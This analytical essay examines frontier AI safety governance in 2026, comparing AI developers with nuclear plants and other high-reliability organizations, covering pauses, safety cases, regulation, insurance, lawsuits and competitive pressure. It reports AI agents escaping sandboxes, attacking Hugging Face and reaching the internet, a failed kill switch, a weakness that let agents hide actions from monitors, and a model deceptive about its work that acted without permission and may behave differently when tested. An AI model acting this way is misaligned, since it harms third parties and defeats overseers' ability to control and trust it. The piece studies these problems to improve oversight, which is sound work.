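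*Prompt detection.* Staff have to notice a failure while they can still limit it, and someone then has to stop the run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could keep working for an hour, the time the long-running model needed to escape its sandbox. OpenAI beat its alert target in September, when its monitors flagged an escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

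The developer has to be able to reverse the step. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post that its model had made, but other people had already seen the post's method for training a small language model faster. OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cite the post. This leak was harmless and even useful, but a new hacking method could have spread the same way.

The developer has to repair the fault and check the repair before taking the next step. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused many research jobs and resumed each one only after assessing it. In August, Help Net Security reported that a significant number of jobs on OpenAI's Astra models were still waiting for safer environments. This caused serious delays, but a developer that trained its next model in the old environment would be no safer, even if it had learned from the accident.

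An example with invented numbers shows why a falling failure rate is not enough. Suppose that each generation of models is half as likely as the last to fail badly, but that a failure does ten times as much harm:

| Generation | Probability of failure | Harm if it fails | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 100 | 2.5 |

The developer is learning, since its models fail less and less often, but expected harm rises fivefold with each generation. To keep expected harm at 0.1, the probability of failure would have to fall to 0.01 and then to 0.001. The chance that none of the three generations fails is about 83% (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975), so most developers in this position would see no failures and conclude that their method works.

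If the harm from each failure grew more slowly than reliability improved, expected harm would fall, and iterative deployment would be a good policy. Nobody knows either rate, but the harm from each failure has probably grown quickly as developers have moved from chatbots, which mostly produce text, to agents that can attack other companies.

Releasing a single generation in steps can greatly reduce expected harm. Suppose the developer first tests its third model in a small trial, where a failure does a harm of only 1, and the trial exposes nine in ten of the serious faults. Expected harm falls from 2.5 to about 0.27, and nearly all the remaining harm comes from faults the trial misses. This works only if the trial limits the harm. If the model can escape, a failure in the trial may be as bad as one after release.

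### David Robinson's essay

In October 2026 David Robinson published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

Robinson wrote that his former colleagues are smart and hardworking and try to make good choices. He blamed a culture of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that they so begin with "unimpeded optimism" that they can solve problems as they arise. He said OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the failures this approach inevitably produces become more serious as the technology improves. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety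 Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as wanting "something much closer to perfection the first time".

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that his examples were the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He argued that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown, yet the labs work with far less redundancy than a nuclear plant. He also feared that the latest models may recognize when their alignment is being tested, behave well, and then act quite differently in real use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

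Robinson thought the problem lay deeper than particular rules or laws. He wrote that labs should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that an inevitable human error "does not open a door to disaster" (quoted in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). He asked AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also asked that scientists find out how to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

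In the WBOI radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson said that iterative deployment had "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots" and that agents had changed what safety requires. He gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The airline's other checks catch the mistake, and he thought governments could make AI companies have such checks too.

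OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

The reply is true, but it only partly answers Robinson's complaint that OpenAI waits for problems to appear. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer. After an agent reached the internet on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as it disclosed in November. Both pauses followed an escape. OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had the model, which answers the complaint better.

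Robinson overstates what nuclear operators achieve. They do not get things nearly perfect the first time, as the faulty seal at Vogtle shows, and they build in redundancy because they expect mistakes. Drudge Retort also quotes him as saying that AI companies don't know how to work this way, "but other people do". Nuclear engineers know how to use hold points and backup systems, but they have never had to contain a system that tries to escape, which is presumably why he also asks for new science.

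### Faults that appear before release

When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019, the model did nothing unless somebody ran it, so keeping it from the public removed almost all the danger. In 2026, an OpenAI research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not released that model and never planned to, so a cautious release policy would have made no difference.

The original argument for iterative deployment doesn't cover failures like this. People who try a new chatbot have chosen to use it and can report its faults, but Hugging Face had made no such choice. Society also can't adapt to a model it doesn't know exists. The model in training is usually the developer's newest, and staff may be running it without the filters a public version would have. OpenAI plans to make the next system safe by learning from the current one, but the next system may already be dangerous while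 it is being trained.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its highest danger level, "Critical". For models at the level below, "High", it requires safeguards for deployment. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, more than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A model can evidently do harm in training before it reaches the level at which the framework requires safeguards during development.

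Using a model internally in small steps is still much better than giving it to all employees at once. OpenAI's trial of the long-running model was limited and monitored, and the company could end it at any time. The sandbox was the weak point, because it kept the trial small only until the model found a way out.

### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case, a written argument that work is acceptably safe, could extend the rule of getting permission before operation to cover training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. British offshore oil companies have had to write them since an inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion, which killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough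 to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes. They recommend that developers:

- clean up training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating
- track whether models recognize tests, and set levels of recognition that block further progress
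- attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model
- store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them
- pause a run automatically when a serious alert comes in

The guidelines do not strictly require a safety case to continue a training run. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, and promised a framework to codify its practices. The guidelines also do not cover internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required an approved one for research jobs that use agents.

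The finished model does not exist when a training run begins, so the developer can't base the safety case for the run on the model being harmless or well behaved. The developer has to argue instead that the barriers will hold whatever the model tries. Because training makes the model more capable, an argument that was sound in the first week may be wrong by the sixth.

The case therefore needs hold points like those in a reactor's start-up. For example, it could require the developer to pause training at certain stages while the partly trained model makes 300 attempts to escape a copy of the sandbox, and to resume only if every attempt fails. By the rule of three, 300 failures would imply an escape rate below about 1%. A rate near 1% would still be too high for a run with thousands of agents, so the developer would need more attempts or another barrier behind the sandbox.

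OpenAI did something like this in August, when it held its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards. The large run began later that month. A proper hold point would have required OpenAI to write down beforehand which results would let the run start.

OpenAI also leaves unclear who must approve a safety case. Its Safety Advisory Group advises on public releases, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI says only that decisions at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the group. A nuclear operator also writes its own safety analysis, but the NRC decides whether it is good enough. OpenAI has yet to specify how much risk is acceptable, how long an approval lasts, or whether anyone outside the company can reject a case.

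A safety case can do more harm than having none if its reviewer is weak. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. Many involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for more than 30 years. A developer whose earlier training runs all ended without trouble could easily make the same assumption, so it should give reviewers enough time and computing power to try to prove the case wrong.

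## The outside conditions that keep hazardous organizations reliable

A developer can give its safety reviewers enough time and computing power one year and cut both the next. In some hazardous industries, outsiders make such cuts difficult. Todd La Porte, who co-founded the Berkeley project, argued in *High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding and At Risk* (1996) that an organization's reliability depends on its surroundings as well as its internal habits.

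### La Porte's claim

La Porte noticed that people outside the operating unit watched HROs closely, including the parent organization, regulators and groups with a stake in safety. They got timely, credible information about operations, and the organizations had ways of dealing with them regularly. Together with his related papers, the claim amounts to four conditions:

- outsiders who watch closely and have access
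- a public that will not tolerate failure
- enough money for spare capacity and training
- penalties for unsafe operation

Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, says that the Berkeley group originally defined a high-reliability organization mainly by its dealings with the institutions around it, and that later writers seem to have forgotten this. Under the original definition, society had to insist that the organization operate without failures. If she is right, a company that copies only the internal habits leaves out much of what made the original organizations unusual.

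None of the organizations the Berkeley group first studied had to compete for customers at the time. An airline cannot switch to a cheaper air traffic control system, the Navy does not lose sales when a carrier delays its flights, and Pacific Gas and Electric had a regional monopoly.

Overseers can belong to the same hierarchy as the unit they oversee. Soule writes in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe* that when a Navy unit has too many close calls, its superiors and regulators first examine how its managers performed, and that outside investigators are rare. He adds that each level criticizes the levels below it more readily than itself, which is a good reason to have some overseers from outside the hierarchy.

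The conditions can also weaken without anyone deciding to reduce safety. *Challenges of Assuring High Reliability When Facing Suicidal Terrorism* (La Porte, 2009) describes American infrastructure with fewer backups and alternatives when something fails, after lighter regulation and economic uncertainty pushed managers to look for efficiency.

### How US nuclear power meets them

The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They have offices on site and the same immediate access as regular employees, and the plant's staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally moves inspectors to another site after seven years at most, so they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

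The NRC can also close a plant. In March 1987 it ordered both reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and neither ran again for about two years. The NRC later fined the company $1.25 million, far less than the company lost in electricity sales during the shutdown.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes nuclear operators share liability for one another's accidents. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of about 95 reactors would share the remaining $9.5 billion, or about $100 million per reactor. Every operator therefore has a financial reason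 to care how well the others run their plants. In a serious accident, operators must also give up some of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

A weakness of the act is that it caps the total at roughly $16 billion and leaves Congress to decide what happens above that. Compensation after Fukushima has come to several times that amount. Operators therefore pay for moderately bad accidents but not the full cost of the worst ones.

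After the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities set up a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to insure their plants. The members own the company and cover one another's losses, and the company sends its own inspectors to their plants.

For decades, most American nuclear plants also had a reliable way to pay for safety. State regulators set electricity prices that let utilities recover their reasonable costs plus a profit, so a utility that replaced a doubtful pump could usually pass the cost on to its customers. From the late 1990s, many plants began selling power in competitive markets instead. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared plants before and after this change. She found no sign that safety had declined, and some measures improved.

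Hausman's result counts against the view that high-reliability organizations need protection from markets. A likely explanation is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so owners who want to sell more power have a reason to avoid faults that close it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to keep a plant closed strengthens this incentive. By contrast, an AI developer's revenue does not automatically stop when one of its test agents breaks into another company's systems.

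The public can punish the whole nuclear industry for one operator's failure. Fourteen months after the Fukushima accident, every reactor in Japan was shut down, including those of companies that had nothing to do with it.

### What surrounds AI developers

The table shows how far each condition held for frontier developers in December 2026. It splits some of La Porte's conditions into parts because developers face some kinds of oversight and penalty but not others.

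| Condition | Mark | Closest thing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors on site | Absent | Outside assessors whom developers invite |
| Outsiders who can demand information | Partial | The EU's AI Office, and state attorneys general with subpoenas |
| Permission before operation | Absent | Developers' own safety reviews |
| Power to withdraw a model | Partial | EU orders covering the EU market |
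| A public that will not tolerate failure | Partial | Widespread concern, with few consequences for developers |
| Money for slack and training | Partial | Large investments, with nothing reserved for safety |
| Penalties and liability | Partial | Fines, and lawsuits that no court has decided |
| Compulsory insurance | Absent | Voluntary policies with many exclusions |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. The European Commission, which houses the office, can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

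Even so, a developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The rules mainly concern models that companies put on the EU market, so it is unclear how far they apply to an unreleased research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code suggests several signs of one. Leaders set the tone, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Employees use the internal reporting channels and say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. These signs closely resemble what the nuclear industry means by safety culture. Surveys are easy to manipulate, since employees may guess which answers their managers want, but the AI Office could learn something by comparing one company's answers from year to year. Meta refused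 to sign the code, although the AI Act still binds it.

American states have weaker powers. Besides requiring incident reports, California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a smaller share for the leading developers, which earn far more. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which California's law does not require. An auditor can find that a company skipped a required test, but is much less likely than a resident inspector to see staff ignore an alert.

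No federal agency licenses frontier models, and the White House accord is voluntary. The federal government has mostly tried to limit what the states do. In 2025 Congress considered a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws but rejected it that July. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Insurance without a loss history

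When Anthropic filed to go public, it warned investors that its insurance might be inadequate. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's statement that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The nuclear industry had much the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so Congress promised another $500 million of public money through the Price-Anderson Act, and later replaced that promise with the shared payments. Nobody has created a similar scheme for AI. A developer can therefore risk causing far more damage than it could pay for, and the victims of a catastrophe would bear most of the loss.

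Insurers are limiting their coverage of AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of 2026. These policies are for businesses in general, so the number is weak evidence of what coverage frontier developers can buy. Some specialist AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out nearly every frontier model.

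Insurers could still help oversee AI developers. Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a summary of a CNBC report, says that specialists think insurers may impose their own standards for using and supervising AI before governments do. A lower premium for a well-tested sandbox would give a developer's finance department a reason to care about sandboxes. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate the cost of the worst case.

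### A worried public and eager investors

Americans were already worried about AI before the incidents of 2026. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, about 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed AI development. Such support is weaker than refusing to tolerate failure, because people can favor rules in a survey and still use the products of a company whose agents broke into another company.

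Investors have been even more tolerant. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing describes risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Bloomberg Law notes that the offering still reportedly attracted orders for six times the shares available. The investors may be rational, because a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, however much harm the company does to other people.

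Developers have far more money available for safety work than most hazardous organizations ever had. But they lack an outside rule that protects that money, such as a utility commission's decision to approve the cost of a backup pump and make customers pay for it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to make a developer legally responsible for its internal testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a considerable number of people.

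Much of the first claim concerns OpenAI's promises. The California Attorney General alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it knew its safeguards were insufficient and was not following its own policies. Nobody disputes that the agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI has admitted that its staff missed warnings. But the state still has to prove that the company misled the public.

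Legal cases based on a developer's promises may also lead its lawyers to recommend a vaguer safety framework, because promising less gives prosecutors fewer statements to call misleading. Nuclear operators cannot reduce their main duties by promising the public less, because their licences set those duties.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained unfairly and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK reports that it also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total will depend on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted the 80 losses of control that the state says OpenAI admitted, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted misleading statements to a million users, they would owe $5 billion. California courts sometimes count this way. In 2022 an appeals court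 upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had been open about what happened and had strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Whoever is right, the dispute shows how little access the state has compared with a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, who can look at the logs without a subpoena.

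No court has ruled on either claim. On 22 November Bonta repeated his allegation that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. A ruling could take years. Local governments in California began a public nuisance case against lead paint makers in 2000, and the companies settled it for $305 million in 2019.

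California also has a financial interest in the companies it oversees. Its businesses attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times reports that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's decision to sue despite this interest suggests the state can act against its short-term interest, at least after a widely publicized attack.

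Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other groups asked the same court for an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the developers have no reliable method of controlling their systems. This claim is much broader than California's and would be harder for a judge to remedy, because a company cannot invent a reliable method of control by a court's deadline the way it can strengthen a sandbox.

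Victims of a serious nuclear accident can rely on rules that Congress wrote in advance, but people harmed by AI may first have to spend years establishing which rules apply. In a federal case over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, plaintiffs say OpenAI should have warned the police about the killer's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The company argues that it had no duty to warn anyone and that product defect law does not apply because ChatGPT is a service.

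### Can a strong culture make up for weak surroundings?

Someone who trusts a particular developer might argue that outside pressure matters less if the company's own people care enough about safety. The best supporting example is the Onagawa nuclear plant in Japan, which was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built the plant nearly 15 metres above the sea, largely because the engineer Yanosuke Hirai insisted on preparing for a very large tsunami. The 2011 tsunami stopped just short of the main buildings. Both plants had the same weak national regulator, so the difference came mostly from inside the companies.

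Onagawa's owners had to win that argument only once, because later managers could not save money by lowering the site. Most safety practices are much easier to reverse. In the early 1980s Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone plant in Connecticut, had one of the best reputations in the American nuclear industry. Its managers then held down spending on the plant to prepare for competition, repairs fell behind, and engineers who raised concerns suffered for it. By the spring of 1996 all three of Millstone's reactors were shut down, and one never ran again.

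The Berkeley group's most famous example came from the US Navy's aircraft carriers, but the Navy let standards slip on other ships. In 2017, two of its destroyers collided with merchant vessels in separate accidents, killing 17 sailors. Congress's auditors found that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June. The Navy had kept the ships too busy for their crews to train properly, and the many traditions that destroyers share with carriers did not make up for the lost training time.

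Outside regulators also fail. Millstone had NRC inspectors on site throughout its decline. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order requiring the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but then let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision. When workers inspected the reactor vessel head, they found a spot where only a thin lining still held in the coolant.

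In both cases, however, the NRC could keep the reactors closed until it was satisfied with the repairs and the management, which took about two years at Davis-Besse and at least as long at Millstone. If an AI developer's culture declined in the same way, no American regulator could stop its training runs until the culture recovered. A state could ask a judge to stop them, but it would first have to find out what was happening inside the company.

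## Commercial competition and the pressure to proceed

In the United States, the people who decide whether to stop a training run usually work for a company that loses money by waiting. Production pressure is the pressure to reduce safety margins in order to meet schedules, cut costs and keep up with competitors. It weakened safety at the Millstone plant over many years. It operates through individual decisions, each of which can look reasonable.

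### A week's delay

Suppose a developer finds an odd result in a safety test just before a launch. Investigating would take a week and cost $20 million in lost sales. There is a 1% chance that the result comes from a fault that would do $5 billion of damage. Launching immediately therefore has an expected cost of $50 million, so the developer should wait.

The manager in charge of the launch may still not want to delay it. The $20 million loss is certain, and her boss will see it this quarter. In 99 cases out of 100, the investigation finds nothing and she appears to have wasted a week. Even in the hundredth case, engineers fix the fault and nobody can be sure that she prevented a disaster. If she launches, she will probably be fine and have an uneventful launch to cite next time.

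The decision also depends on who pays for the damage. If the company would bear only $1 billion of the $5 billion, investigating would save it $10 million on average but cost it $20 million. Even a rational company would then launch without investigating, because outsiders carry most of the risk.

### Two developers

A rival makes this worse. Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or hasty with their next model. If both are careful, each earns 10. If only one is hasty, it takes customers from its rival and earns 14, while the rival earns 4. If both are hasty, neither gains an edge and each earns 8. Each hasty developer also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company 50. On average, one hasty developer costs each company 2.5, and two cost each company 5. The table shows what one developer can expect to earn.

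| Its own choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| Hasty | 14 − 2.5 = 11.5 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

A developer gets 1.5 more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore rush, and each ends up with 3 when it could have had 10 if neither had rushed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the real developers.

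A penalty of 2 for haste makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. A hasty developer then earns 9.5, compared with 10 for a careful one, if the rival is careful, and 1 compared with 1.5 if the rival is hasty. Liability could have the same effect without a penalty if it raised the cost of a disaster to each developer above 80. A developer would also choose care out of self-interest if it came to believe that its own haste added more than 8 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

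The numbers are invented, and modest changes to them alter the problem. If a lone hasty developer earned 12 instead of 14, each would prefer to be careful as long as the other was, and they would only need to trust each other. The example also leaves out the public, who might lose far more than the two companies. And it assumes the developers choose once, when they compete again with every model. A developer that rushes gains 1.5 now, but if its rival responds by always rushing, it loses 7 in every later round. That threat could keep both careful if each can see what the other is doing. It fails if a developer believes that whoever wins the next round wins everything.

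### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace.

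Anthropic repeated this reasoning in a June essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). It wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", and that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". It added that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

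In the two-developer example, Anthropic is right that the careful company does badly. But the example doesn't support the claim that one company's restraint makes everyone less safe, since the chance of disaster is 5% with one hasty developer and 10% with two. That claim holds only if a careful developer makes its rivals safer by staying at the frontier, perhaps because they copy its methods. This may be true of Anthropic. However, as Felstead points out, every developer may believe it is the careful one, and then they all keep going.

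Anthropic had loosened a promise before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic committed in its 2023 policy to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old rule and that it did publish capability thresholds for the fourth level. OpenAI's 2025 framework also let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

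These changes are good evidence that competition weakens written commitments, because in February the company itself gave competition as the reason. They are weaker evidence about what a developer does when its own agents escape its control.

### When developers stopped

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in three months. The two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack covered reinforcement learning on models meant for release. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

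The second pause began after an agent reached the internet on 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Unusually, the benefit of waiting was visible, and other companies shared in it because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

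Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI waited long enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

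During the second pause, OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so it did not lose all of its investment. On CNBC, Altman described the decision as normal, since users would not have liked the model. If so, the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that customers loved but that was dangerous to other people.

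Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments for several weeks in August. In November it went further and postponed pretraining its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. Anthropic was in a better financial position to delay than most companies, having just raised $81 billion in its share offering, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes.

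The developers would not have delayed if rushing were always to their advantage. They most likely did so because the summer's attacks raised their own estimates of the risk, which in the example is enough to make caution the better choice. But fear of a recent accident fades, and all of these delays were short. Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a developer can slow down without having had an accident of its own, though it too came only months after the attack on Hugging Face.

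### Proposals to slow down together

In July, employees of several leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to stop immediately.

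Anthropic's chief executive made a fuller proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for acting now because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in each company, setting common standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

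Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one and no developer complied, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He believes an extra year or two would be very useful now. A delay helps only if people have work to do during it, so that is a sensible test for any delay.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI's role in improving itself. It still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". Under the plan, regulators could block training inside a company as well as releases. This power would act like the penalty in the two-developer example and would bind companies that never volunteered.

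In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating as weak. To halt training, the Commerce Secretary would have to convince a single federal court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin is a critic working from a leaked text, but if he describes it correctly, developers would have little reason to fear being ordered to stop training.

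On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain thresholds until they can better monitor and understand their models. He would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

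The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the logarithm of perplexity that OpenAI measured for its models on text from the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects another large change between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that began solving open problems, and OpenAI expects the next change at about 2.0. Small differences in perplexity can therefore accompany large differences in what a model can do.

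Pachocki admits two weaknesses in a limit on perplexity: developers test on different text, and a model can become more capable by reasoning at length without its perplexity falling. The second weakness is serious. OpenAI's research model was dangerous in July partly because it had been trained to persist and to cooperate with other agents, and a limit on perplexity alone might have missed that. OpenAI does want other evaluations alongside the limit.

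On 30 November OpenAI endorsed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, adding that there should be limits on how far AI can surpass people, even if the AI is perfectly aligned. It said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify. It also said it was making safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Shared thresholds would help with this, but the post names no penalty for crossing one. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki had not said where the first threshold should be or when it should apply. Altman called the plan to limit superintelligence "a high-level idea".

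### The charge of a cartel

American law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and courts usually condemn such agreements without considering the reasons for them. Felstead explains that a joint pause needs firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating to work, but a plaintiff would use these same features to prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

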